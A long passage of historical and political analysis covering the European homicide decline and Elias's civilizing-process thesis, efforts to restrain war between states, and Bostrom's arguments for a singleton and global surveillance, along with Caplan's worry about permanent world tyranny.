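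Contrary to a simple version of the bellicist theory, war did not force Poland to build a stronger state, partly because its neighbours wanted it weak. Russia and Prussia defended the nobles' liberties and paid deputies to block reform. After losing about a third of its territory in 1772, Poland adopted a constitution in 1791 that abolished the single-deputy veto and banned confederations. A group of magnates formed one anyway and asked Catherine the Great of Russia for help, and her army overthrew the new government. By the end of 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided what was left of the country.

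## The fall of homicide in Europe and the civilizing-process thesis

By 1800, rulers in most of western Europe had taken private armies away from their nobles. In the north-west, the homicide rate among ordinary people had also fallen far below its medieval level. The best-known explanation linking the two changes comes from *The Civilizing Process* (1939), by the German sociologist Norbert Elias. He argued that people learned to restrain themselves as kings took control of the use of force.

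### Elias's chain

Elias, like Tilly after him, begins with lords who fight each other until one dominates a territory. The winner's family then has the only army and the only right to tax.

When a territory is at peace, people trade more and specialise. A weaver who buys his bread and sells his cloth depends on dozens of people he will never meet. If he loses his temper, he may lose customers or credit, so he has reason to think ahead.

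Nobles had to change more. A knight in his own castle could answer an insult with a sword, but at court he lived on royal pensions and offices, among rivals who would use any outburst against him. So he learned to hide his anger and to study other people's moods.

At first people restrain themselves because they fear the consequences. They then teach their children to feel ashamed of losing control, and the children grow up restraining themselves out of habit. Townspeople copy the manners of the court, and poorer people eventually copy the townspeople.

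Elias took much of his evidence from books of manners. In 1530 Erasmus told boys how to blow their noses and where to spit. Later writers dropped many such instructions, and Elias inferred that readers no longer needed them. He had no series of homicide rates, so the historians who started compiling them decades later were testing his theory on evidence he had not used.

### How historians count medieval killings

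In 1278 royal judges came to London and heard about 145 killings from the 25 years since their last visit, or about six a year. If the city had 40,000 people, its homicide rate was about 15 per 100,000. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, by the criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003), uses this case to explain how such rates are estimated. In 1981 Ted Robert Gurr plotted some thirty such estimates for England and drew a curve through them, which fell from about 20 per 100,000 in the late Middle Ages to 10 around 1600 and 1 in the twentieth century.

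Eisner collected about 390 estimates of homicide rates across western Europe, which historians had made from coroners' inquests, trial records and lists of people banished for homicide. His average for all regions is 32 killings per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, 19 in the sixteenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth. The table gives the rates by region in the same unit, and an asterisk marks averages based on fewer than five estimates.

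| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | 56* |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 6* | 24 | 11 | 32* |
| 1650–1699 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 3* | – |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 7* | 12* |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 8* | 9 |
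| 1800–1824 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 18 |
| 1875–1899 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term* (2026) still relies on Eisner's historical series, which it combines with modern death records from the World Health Organization.

Missing records can make the early rates too low. In late medieval and early modern Amsterdam, perhaps as few as one killing in ten led to a trial. A change of source can also look like a change in behaviour. The drop from 37 to 16 in Germany and Switzerland probably arose because historians used banishment lists for the fourteenth century and trial records for the fifteenth.

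*Hard numbers*, by Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues, argues that historians have also made early rates too high by treating low counts as signs of lost records. Carl Hammer had coroners' rolls for six years in 1340s Oxford, but he left out the first and last years, which had few killings, and arrived at a rate of 110. For Nuremberg, Martin Schüßler left out every year without a recorded killing, even when the records for that year listed other crimes. Schwerhoff and his colleagues put those years back and got an average of 7.5, compared with 20 in Eisner's database. Unreliable estimates of medieval populations add further error.

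Better medicine makes the fall in violence look larger than it was. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about half of homicide victims lived for more than a day after the attack, and modern doctors could have saved most of them.

The fall in homicide is very probably real, even if these errors are large. Suppose the medieval average of 32 is three times too high and modern doctors would have saved half the victims. The comparable medieval rate would then be about 5, still nearly four times the twentieth-century average. The timing of the fall is much less certain, particularly in England, where almost no usable records survive between about 1350 and 1559, the period in which the average fell from 23 to 7.

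### Students with knives

Eisner, Brown and colleagues mapped 355 killings from fourteenth-century coroners' inquests in *Spatial Dynamics of Homicide in Medieval English Cities* (2025). *Broken Skulls and the State!* reports that they estimated 20 to 30 killings per 100,000 people a year in London and York and 90 to 100 in Oxford. Popular Science's *Grisly medieval murders detailed in new interactive maps* reported an earlier estimate from the project of 60 to 75 for Oxford. Oxford had about 6,000 people, so one extra killing a year raises its rate by about 17 per 100,000.

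Students did much of the killing in Oxford. The University of Cambridge reports that coroners described 75% of the city's killers with a known background, and 72% of its victims, as *clericus*, which usually meant a member of the university. These men answered to lenient church courts, and Oxford had the lowest arrest rate of the three cities. In terms of the first section's game, both the chance of being caught and the penalty were small. But Oxford also had unusually many young men living away from their families in rival factions, and three cities are too few to separate the effect of this from that of weak enforcement.

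Many killings in medieval London took place in busy, prosperous streets such as Westcheap. This fits Elias's view that respectable men of the time fought as readily as poor ones.

### Did nobles change first?

If restraint spread down from the court, nobles should have given up violence before other people did. Nobles were often violent in Venice between 1324 and 1406, when they made up about 4% of the population but 22% of the people whom the courts dealt with for assault. In Amsterdam after 1620, wealthy citizens seem to have stopped fighting while poorer men went on using knives. Where homicide stayed high, nobles went on killing too. Sardinian nobles of the late eighteenth century committed about 37 homicides per 100,000 a year, about the same rate as other Sardinians.

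Eisner has also studied 1,513 European monarchs who ruled between 600 and 1800, about 15% of whom were murdered. In his lecture *Tendencias historicas y diferencias transnacionales en los homicidios*, he compares these deaths with killings of other prominent people and with the general homicide rate, and argues that elites became peaceful first. Elias would predict this order, but it doesn't prove that ordinary people were copying their superiors, since stronger courts could have reached the two groups at different times.

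Cummins (2017), in *Lifespans of the European Elite, 800–1800*, estimates that about 30% of noble men died in battle before 1550 and less than 5% afterwards. He used genealogical records of 115,650 nobles, which usually give a date of death but no cause. When far more men died on the same day than chance would explain, they had probably died in battle.

This is strong evidence that European nobles stopped being warriors in the old sense, though genealogists may have recorded the dates of deaths in famous battles more reliably than the dates of deaths in bed. It is weaker evidence that nobles became gentle, because armies grew enormously after 1550 and most of those who died in them were commoners. The change also came more than a century too early to be explained by Elias's favourite example, Louis XIV's court at Versailles.

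### Strong states with many murders

Elias's theory implies that homicide should have fallen first where rulers had the most control over the use of force. France would be the natural place to test this, since Elias based much of his argument on its kings, but Eisner's 2003 series include hardly any French data.

The countries with better records fit the thesis badly. Homicide fell early in the Netherlands and England. The Dutch Republic was a loose union of provinces and cities with no absolute monarch, and England had a small bureaucracy and, for most of the period, few soldiers. Italian cities had far more police, between one for every 145 inhabitants and one for every 800, and their governments were at least as bureaucratic as England's. Yet Rome still had an estimated 30 to 70 killings per 100,000 people a year around 1600.

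A defender of Elias can reply that absolute monarchy is a poor measure of a state's strength. English kings had claimed jurisdiction over homicide since the Middle Ages, and by the eighteenth century the English and the Dutch paid more tax per head than the French. A city council in Holland could also monopolise force inside its walls without a king. The reply is reasonable, but it shifts attention from how many men a government could send against its subjects to how willingly they cooperated.

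Distrust of the state may also have kept homicide high in Sicily after Italy was unified in 1861. Between 1880 and 1884 the district of Palermo had 45.1 homicides per 100,000 people a year and Milan had 3.6, although both had the same king and parliament. Many Sicilians regarded the new government as foreign, and private strongmen sold the protection it failed to provide. Milan was also richer and more literate, so distrust may explain only part of the difference.

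In colonial New England, the homicide rate among European settlers fell from over 100 per 100,000 adults before 1637 to between 7 and 9 over the next four decades, and to about 1 by the end of the eighteenth century. The historian Randolph Roth found that homicide fell as the colonists came to feel solidarity with one another, as Protestants and as whites, against Native Americans, the French and a Catholic king. He found that stronger courts and better policing did not explain the decline.

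The United States as a whole did not follow Europe. Its homicide rate was about 10 per 100,000 in 1980, when most of western Europe had a rate near 1, even though its government was not weak. Pieter Spierenburg, a Dutch historian who follows Elias, argued that democracy came to America too early. Americans won control of their government before it had disarmed them, so many still believed that a man should defend himself. His explanation fits the American record, but he devised it to explain that record, so the fit doesn't count as a successful prediction.

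### The rise between 1580 and 1630

Stuart Carroll's *Enmity and Violence in Early Modern Europe* raises a different difficulty. It shows that the English murder rate rose sharply in the 1580s and 1590s. Indictments peaked in the 1620s and did not return to their mid-sixteenth-century level until the early eighteenth century. Carroll also argues that killings were much more common than court records suggest. According to *The long tail of elite violence*, a review of the book in Engelsberg Ideas, he finds the same broad pattern across Europe, with a steep fall only from the 1720s.

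Englishmen were importing new codes of polite behaviour from the Continent in the same decades that homicide rose. Some of what they learned encouraged violence. Carroll points to ideals borrowed from Cicero, which let a man pursue a private enemy and call it a public service. Courtiers also took up the duel, so a well-mannered gentleman might still kill someone over a slight.

Elias never claimed that restraint grew smoothly, and hunger and returning soldiers may have raised the homicide rate for a time. Roth found a similar rise in Scandinavia and France, so a common shock is plausible. But if the theory allows homicide to rise for several decades, it is hard to refute with homicide figures.

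Carroll's dates weaken the thesis's claim about manners more than its claim about the state. If killing fell steeply only after 1720, the fall came after kings had built large standing armies and drawn their nobles to court. Sweden doesn't fit Carroll's dates, because its homicide rate began falling around 1620 and was down to 1.3 per 100,000 people by 1754, when national death statistics began.

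### Sermons, shops, books and trust

Some historians credit religion for the decline. In Swedish towns, killings fell from about 1630, while the Lutheran clergy were preaching about sin and human dignity, and two historians of the period found no increase in state intervention that could explain it. But killings also fell in Catholic Brussels, from about 20 per 100,000 people in the fifteenth century to 4 or 5 in the seventeenth, while Italy remained violent despite its own Catholic reform movement. So neither Protestantism nor religious discipline in general is enough to explain the decline.

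Elias's causal explanation already includes trade, and Adam Smith thought commerce had brought order to the countryside. The Dutch case fits this view, but Florence and Venice were among the most commercial cities in medieval Europe and also among the more violent.

Eisner has suggested that reading trained people in self-control. He compared 13 European regions in half-century periods from 1450 to 1800 and found that book production accounted for 54% of the variation in homicide rates, with both on logarithmic scales. But book production rose and homicide fell in most of these regions over the same centuries, so almost anything else that grew steadily, such as the number of clocks, might account for the variation equally well.

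The French sociologist Émile Durkheim thought people killed less as they became less bound to their families and other groups. In fourteenth-century Zurich, for example, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed to death another butcher who had called the Oechen family villains. The judges ruled it an honourable manslaughter, and Oechen paid a fine and went on to live a respectable life. By about 1530 Zurich's courts had stopped accepting this defence.

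Fights of this kind account for most of the decline. Women made up about 7% of homicide victims before 1600, when the overall rate was around 30 per 100,000 people, and about 27% in the eighteenth century, when it was around 3. Killings of women therefore fell from roughly 2 per 100,000 to 0.8, while killings of men fell from 28 to 2. Explaining the decline means explaining why men stopped fighting each other in taverns and streets, which Durkheim and Elias both try to do.

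Trust in government may explain more of the geographic variation in homicide. A man who expects a fair hearing can take an insult or a debt to court without looking weak. Witnesses who trust the judges will testify, which raises the chance of punishment without more police. In *The ultimate causes of various kinds of homicide* (2010), Roth writes that he and others have traced a persistent correlation between trust in government and low homicide rates through the histories of dozens of nations. He suggests that people who feel their government is against them become angrier and more ready to attack strangers and friends, partly through changes in hormones. This explanation is much more speculative than the correlation.

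Amy Nivette and Eisner tested the idea on modern countries and found more homicide where governments had less legitimacy, that is, where people were less inclined to accept their right to rule. These countries also tend to have more corruption and inequality, and a high murder rate gives people good reason to lose faith in their government. The study therefore can't establish that legitimacy came first. But legitimacy explains homicide in Palermo, Rome and New England better than the number of soldiers or policemen does.

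Western European homicide rates also roughly doubled between the 1950s and the early 1990s, although doctors were saving more of the wounded and no government had lost control of its territory. In *Modernity Strikes Back*, Eisner attributes most of the rise to fights between men in public, and suggests that ideals of how to live had changed. The rates stayed close to 1 per 100,000 people a year because they had started so low. Still, violence among a state's subjects can rise while the state's control of force stays constant.

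Elias's thesis is probably most defensible in a modest form, which holds that a government that suppresses private armies and settles disputes makes it possible for people to stop defending their honour with knives. Whether they do stop seems to depend on whether they trust that government and what their neighbours think of a man who walks away from a fight.

### Killings that homicide rates leave out

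Homicide rates count only killings that a government treats as crimes. In the table, the average for Germany and Switzerland was only 1.4 in 1925–49 and fell to 0.9 by 1950–74. During the earlier period, the German state murdered millions of people, including Elias's mother.

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued that the killing depended on the things Elias had associated with civilization. The Nazi state had a secure monopoly of force, and its officials could organize murder calmly, as office work. Elias came to describe Nazi rule as a breakdown of civilization, but Bauman's point about self-control is hard to dismiss, because someone who has learned not to hit people in anger may still sign a deportation order.

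The usual reply, which is correct, is that private killing and state killing are separate quantities, and that Elias's theory, at least as historians of crime have used it, concerns private killing. State killing also didn't simply replace private killing. Eisner's records from 17 European cities and territories suggest that executions became rarer too as homicide fell in the early modern period.

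But their subjects ran both risks. The Soviet police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, or about 210 per 100,000 a year, more than six times Eisner's medieval homicide average. Spread over a century, those executions would add only about 4 per 100,000 to the yearly risk. The famine of 1932–33, for which Stalin's government was largely responsible, killed at least 5 million people and would add about another 30 per 100,000 over the same period, which is roughly the medieval homicide rate.

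## No ruler above the rulers: attempts to pacify relations between states

Governments that stopped their subjects from fighting one another still kept armies for war with other states. Hobbes described the kings of his day as standing in the "posture of Gladiators", with guns along their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. He counted this readiness to fight as war, which suggests that kings, like their subjects, needed a common power over them. Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, called this kind of reasoning from individuals to states the domestic analogy.

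David Singh Grewal points out in a 2016 essay that Hobbes never proposed a global sovereign, although later theorists extended his argument that far. Hobbes's reason was that armed kings protect the "Industry" of their subjects, so rivalry between kings does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without a ruler. A farmer behind a guarded frontier can still plant a field and expect to harvest it.

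In the first section's game, a ruler raises each neighbour's payoff from 1 to 3, so each would hand over up to 2 to have one. Suppose two kingdoms in an armed standoff get 2.5 each, because their people can go on working. A ruler over both could then add at most 0.5 to each kingdom's payoff. Hobbes's sovereign may take as much as he likes, so submitting to him could leave both kingdoms worse off than the standoff does.

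The value of such a ruler depends on how destructive wars are. Hobbes published his book three years after the Thirty Years' War ended, so his reason was already hard to apply to Germany. *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022) adds that nuclear weapons now expose whole states to sudden destruction. It also argues that Hobbes valued a state only for the safety of its people, so he had no reason to prefer many states to one if one protected people better. This is a fair reading of his principles, but it doesn't show that a single state would protect people better.

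Hobbes approved of leagues between states, which he called "profitable for the time they last", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent league, in which a congress would judge disputes between Europe's princes and all the members would attack any prince who defied it. Rousseau thought this league would last forever if it existed for a single day. But he thought only a revolution could create it, and that the revolution might do more harm than the league would prevent. Kant wanted a federation without the powers of a state, because he feared that a universal monarchy would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

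### Ending privateering

States have had more success jointly suppressing private violence at sea. A privateer was a private ship with a government licence to capture enemy merchant ships and sell them. Privateers gave a country with a small navy a cheap way to fight. American privateers captured more than a thousand British ships in the War of 1812.

In the Declaration of Paris of 1856, seven powers, including Britain, France and Russia, agreed to abolish privateering. Most other seafaring states soon joined them. Janice Thomson, in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), argues that rulers had licensed private violence because it was cheap and easy to disown, but then found they could not control it. Privateers often turned to piracy when a war ended, and their attacks could drag a government into conflicts it didn't want. The ban was also part of a bargain in which Britain, which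 had the largest merchant fleet and the most to fear from privateers, agreed to stop seizing most enemy goods carried on neutral ships.

The United States refused to sign the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which abolished privateering, unless navies also stopped capturing private property. When the Confederacy licensed privateers in 1861, Britain and other neutral countries closed their ports to captured ships, and privateering soon became unprofitable. In 1898 the United States announced that it would not use privateers against Spain, though it had never joined the declaration.

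The ban on privateering needed no international police because a privateer depended on governments for his licence, and on ports and courts to sell what he took. Each state only had to restrain its own subjects, which it was already learning to do on land. But no state gave up its own power to attack shipping, and the German navy's submarines sank about 5,000 merchant ships in the First World War.

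### Outlawing war

In August 1928 fifteen states signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact, renouncing war as an instrument of national policy and promising to settle their disputes peacefully. More than sixty states eventually joined, including Germany, Italy and Japan. The pact had no court and no penalties, and Japan invaded Manchuria three years later.

Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, two Yale law professors, defend the pact in *The Internationalists* (2017). Before 1928, they argue, a state could lawfully go to war over an unpaid debt and keep the land it won. Neutral countries had to treat both sides alike, so even an embargo against the attacker alone was unlawful. The pact removed the legal basis for these rules. Governments could now cut off trade with a conqueror and refuse to recognise the conquest. In an earlier article, Hathaway and Shapiro called this kind of exclusion "outcasting" and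 compared it to outlawry in medieval Iceland.

Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro calculate in *The Internationalists* that an average state had a 1.33% chance of losing territory to conquest in any year between 1816 and 1928, and a 0.17% chance after 1948. At those rates, the chance of losing territory at least once in seventy years fell from about 61% to 11%. The area conquered each year fell by about 95%.

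But the fall came after the Second World War, at about the same time as nuclear weapons, American power and the United Nations. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the victors returned most of the land states had seized after 1928, which suggests that they took the new rule seriously. However, the Soviet Union kept the Baltic states and much of eastern Poland. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued that the book gave no good reason to credit the pact at all. Dan Altman found in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare, but that states still seized small areas they hoped the victim would not fight for.

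Russia has tried to take much more than a small area of Ukraine. Most governments condemned the 2022 invasion, and many imposed sanctions or sent weapons. *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* emphasises that no nearby NATO country sent its own forces to stop it. Outcasting made the war harder for Russia but did not end it. Similarly, the verdict against Hrafnkel had little effect until somebody rode to his farm to enforce it.

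### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up to an international authority. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspectors could not reliably police national uranium plants, because a government could switch them to making bombs. It proposed that the authority own the mines and plants. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant openly, which would warn everyone else.

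Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added that violators should face swift and certain punishment, and that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet alternative.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Control of dangerous mines and plants | An international authority owns or manages them | Each state keeps its own |
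| Destruction of existing bombs | After the control system is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment of violators | No veto | National laws, with the veto kept in the Security Council |

The Soviet government objected that the authority would interfere in its economy, and that the United States and its friends would have a majority on it. With no veto to stop it, this majority could lawfully order a war against the Soviet Union. The Americans would also keep their bombs while foreign officials surveyed Soviet mines and factories. The American objection to Gromyko's plan was equally serious, since nobody could have checked whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb, which it was.

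Acheson thought the punishment clause only gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse. Only a war could punish a great power, and a vote would not make that war easier to fight. Suppose a violation would do 20 units of harm to the other powers and a war to stop it would do them 100. They would do better to tolerate the violation, and a government that knows this has little to fear from the treaty's penalties. The authority in the first section's game could deter attackers because it was much stronger than either of them.

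The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. Historians disagree about whether a plan without Baruch's clause could have succeeded. Success seems unlikely, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme the year before and Truman did not want to disarm until he was sure that nobody else could arm. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

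### Inspection without enforcement

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has a much smaller task. It helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but it does not own their plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept its inspections, while the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their bombs. If the agency finds a violation, its board can report it to the Security Council, where those same five countries have a veto.

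This arrangement has probably helped to limit the number of nuclear powers. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Inspection gave governments some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs, which matters most to states that would arm only out of fear. Alliances and pressure from the superpowers also helped.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has worked less well against governments determined to have a bomb. It reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, and North Korea tested a weapon in 2006. In June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. This enforcement was closer to self-help than to policing, because each government decided for itself whether to attack.

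### Has war between great powers declined?

The great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953, although no authority rules over them. Pinker treats this long peace as part of a wider decline in violence, which he attributes partly to trade, democracy and international organisations. Others attribute the peace mainly to nuclear weapons.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb challenged the claim in 2016, using estimates of war deaths over the past two thousand years. A few enormous wars caused most of the deaths, and in their data such wars come more than a century apart on average. Several decades without such a war are therefore weak evidence of change. Past averages also understate the danger, since the worst war that could happen is probably not in the record.

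Part of the disagreement is about which wars to count. If wars of a given kind break out at random, the chance of 75 years without one depends on how often they usually occur.

| Average gap between wars | Chance of 75 peaceful years |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 2% |
| 50 years | 22% |
| 100 years | 47% |

Great powers fought each other roughly once every twenty years between 1815 and 1945, and by that standard the peace between them since 1953 is very unusual. The absence of another war on the scale of the two world wars, however, could easily be luck. Pinker replied to Taleb that he had described a change in the past and had not promised that it would last. Their positions are compatible, because wars between great powers could have become rarer without becoming less deadly.

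In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested whether conflict between states had declined by comparing the number of conflicts with the number of pairs of countries that had a realistic opportunity to fight. He found that the rate at which states used force against each other did not fall until the end of the Cold War, and he did not find that wars had become less likely to escalate. His measure includes many minor clashes, so his results are better evidence against a general decline in conflict than against a decline in wars between great powers. He also found that groups of states under a shared international order could be peaceful among themselves, while rival orders tended to clash.

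### Is a world state inevitable?

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that peace of this kind is only a stage on the way to a world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. National governments could survive under it and even keep their armies, but they would have to obey its decisions about using them.

In his account, people and nations want others to recognise them as equals with rights, and they fight when others refuse. Without a common power above them, they can go to war, and fear of one another drives them to develop ever more destructive weapons. As war becomes more destructive, states stop trying to conquer each other, then learn to settle disputes without fighting, and then promise to defend one another. These promises remain voluntary, so nobody's rights are secure until a world state can enforce those rights.

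Wendt admits that the great powers have the least to gain from this last step. He expects small states and armed groups to acquire weapons that threaten the great powers, which will then prefer a common authority to facing a growing number of enemies. So far, the great powers have mostly tried to stop others from getting such weapons. Wendt also concedes that governments may prefer a nuclear standoff to giving up their sovereignty, because an attacker cannot expect to survive.

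Wendt cites Carneiro's estimate of 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, against fewer than 200 states today. At that average rate of merging, it would take about another 2,000 years to reach a single state. Wendt guesses that it will take less than 100, though he says his argument doesn't depend on the date. He also allows for reversals along the way, which makes the theory very hard to refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats him as something of an outlier, since practically nobody else in these debates supports a world government with the coercive powers of a state.

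### A group with no rivals

Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect the opposite. States spread partly by outcompeting their neighbours, but a world state would have none to compete with. In Price's equation, a custom that disadvantages the individuals who follow it can spread through selection between groups only if the groups differ. If all of humanity is one group, the variance between groups, V_B, is zero, and such selection can't favour the custom however much it would benefit the world.

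Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to the environment in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*. They argue that competition rewarded groups that grew larger and extracted more from nature. Protecting the climate and the oceans would probably require global laws and technical systems, but they estimate that humanity lacks the population structure needed to evolve them. They expect this pattern of competition to hinder global solutions and to intensify unless people deliberately change it.

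Waring and colleagues write about pollution and resources, so their argument applies to a peacekeeping authority only by extension. It also leaves room for negotiation, which Powers and colleagues consider the main source of human institutions. States agreed to end privateering even though the world as a whole had no outside rival. But most of them gave up little by agreeing, whereas a world authority would ask the strongest states to give up their main means of defence.

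Wendt considers the related difficulty that nations usually define themselves against outsiders. He suggests that a world state could define itself against its own violent past, as modern Germany does against the Nazi state. Memories of war helped unite western Europe after 1945, but they did much less for the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded in 1920. Germany and Japan announced in 1933 that they were leaving it, and by the end of 1941 all the great powers were at war again.

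## A single world authority backed by surveillance

The United Nations replaced the League after an even deadlier war. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, calls the two bodies the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, and suggests that another catastrophe could speed up the creation of a stronger one. He uses "singleton", the mathematical term for a set with one member, to mean any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

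The agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy. It can also exercise effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The United Nations can do neither, since five of its members can veto any action against themselves.

A singleton could be a government, such as a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship, but it could also be a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Even a moral code might count, if people everywhere followed it and it was detailed enough to coordinate what the world does. Such a code could spread without a conquest if it told its followers to favour one another over everyone else. Once enough people followed it and could recognise each other, outsiders would gain by joining.

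Bostrom thinks a singleton, or single world authority, could prevent arms races and a wasteful rush to colonise space, and keep whoever first gains a decisive technological lead from seizing most of the world's wealth. It could also stop competition from gradually producing a world that nobody wants. He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because bands gave way to chiefdoms and chiefdoms to states. That trend is weak evidence that states will give way to a singleton, because states grew largely by fighting weaker neighbours, while the last few powers would have to merge by agreement or by a war between nuclear states.

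### Drawing inventions from an urn

Bostrom gave a more urgent reason for a strong world authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

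Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that a bomb could be made from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. No government could have kept this secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from circulation. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, there would have been hundreds of them worldwide.

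Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world order changes enough. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He calls the present order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and describes three features of it. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the worst crimes. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

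| Bostrom's label | Source of the danger | Imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors gain by causing mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer |
| Type 2b | Many people gain from small harms that add up | Emissions that warm the planet by 15°C or more |
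| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden risk | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

Missile submarines made a successful first strike very hard, because the victim could always retaliate. If both sides could track and destroy all of each other's submarines, each would be like the frightened man in the first section's game, who attacks only because he expects to be attacked. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligent AI could create similar pressure. The leading developer might have to launch a system before it was safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless.

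The hidden risk also has a precedent. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Nine years earlier, their colleagues had relied on calculations, which were correct, to rule out a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere.

### Why Bostrom wants both policing and world governance

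Halting technological development would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, which Bostrom considers a catastrophe in itself. Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilization would help little. Suppose a million people would use some new weapon, and devastating civilization could take anywhere from one to a million attackers, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would prevent disaster only if more than 500,000 were needed, which has about a 5% chance of being true.

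Punishment doesn't deter such people either, since they are willing to die. The police therefore have to stop them before they act, and no state comes close to doing this every time. At western Europe's annual homicide rate of about 1 per 100,000 people, the world would still have some 80,000 killings a year.

Even perfect policing inside each country would not stop governments themselves from launching the first strike. Bostrom adds that stronger control at home may have made wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. Some governments might also refuse to monitor their citizens. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single unmonitored country would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares a country that refuses, even out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

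### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the video and sound in real time. If it detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Encryption would give little protection, because the cameras could see what people typed.

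Bostrom calculates that if such surveillance cost about $140 per person a year, a figure he assumes rather than estimates, the whole world could have it for less than 1% of world output. At that rate, covering the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.1 trillion. This is below 1% of world output after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries, but slightly above it at market exchange rates. He thinks the system might still save money by nearly eliminating many crimes.

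Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He counts the danger of a black ball as one reason for more surveillance and world governance, says almost nothing about the reasons against them, and offers "no judgment about the overall balance".

He also considers building a monitoring system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he admits would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He reasons that a reliable system would take years to build, while a laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. As a safeguard, several independent bodies might each have to agree before the system could operate, but whoever controlled the police could presumably also replace those bodies.

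### A tyranny with no rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan fears that a world government could become a permanent tyranny. Econlib's *What the Future Holds* summarizes his argument, which he published in full in 2008. Nazi Germany fell after less than thirteen years because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died because their successors did not want to rule the same way.

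A totalitarian regime that wants to last must raise successors who still believe in it. Successors who see how people live in freer countries may lose their faith, but a regime that shuts out foreign influence falls behind its rivals. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, but has become far poorer than South Korea. A world government would have no rivals, so isolating its future leaders would do it little harm.

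On his blog, Bet On It, Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork. The career advice group 80,000 Hours puts the risk much lower in its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, because most long-lasting tyrannies would eventually end. This objection is weak, since Caplan's estimate includes governments that fall after a thousand years.

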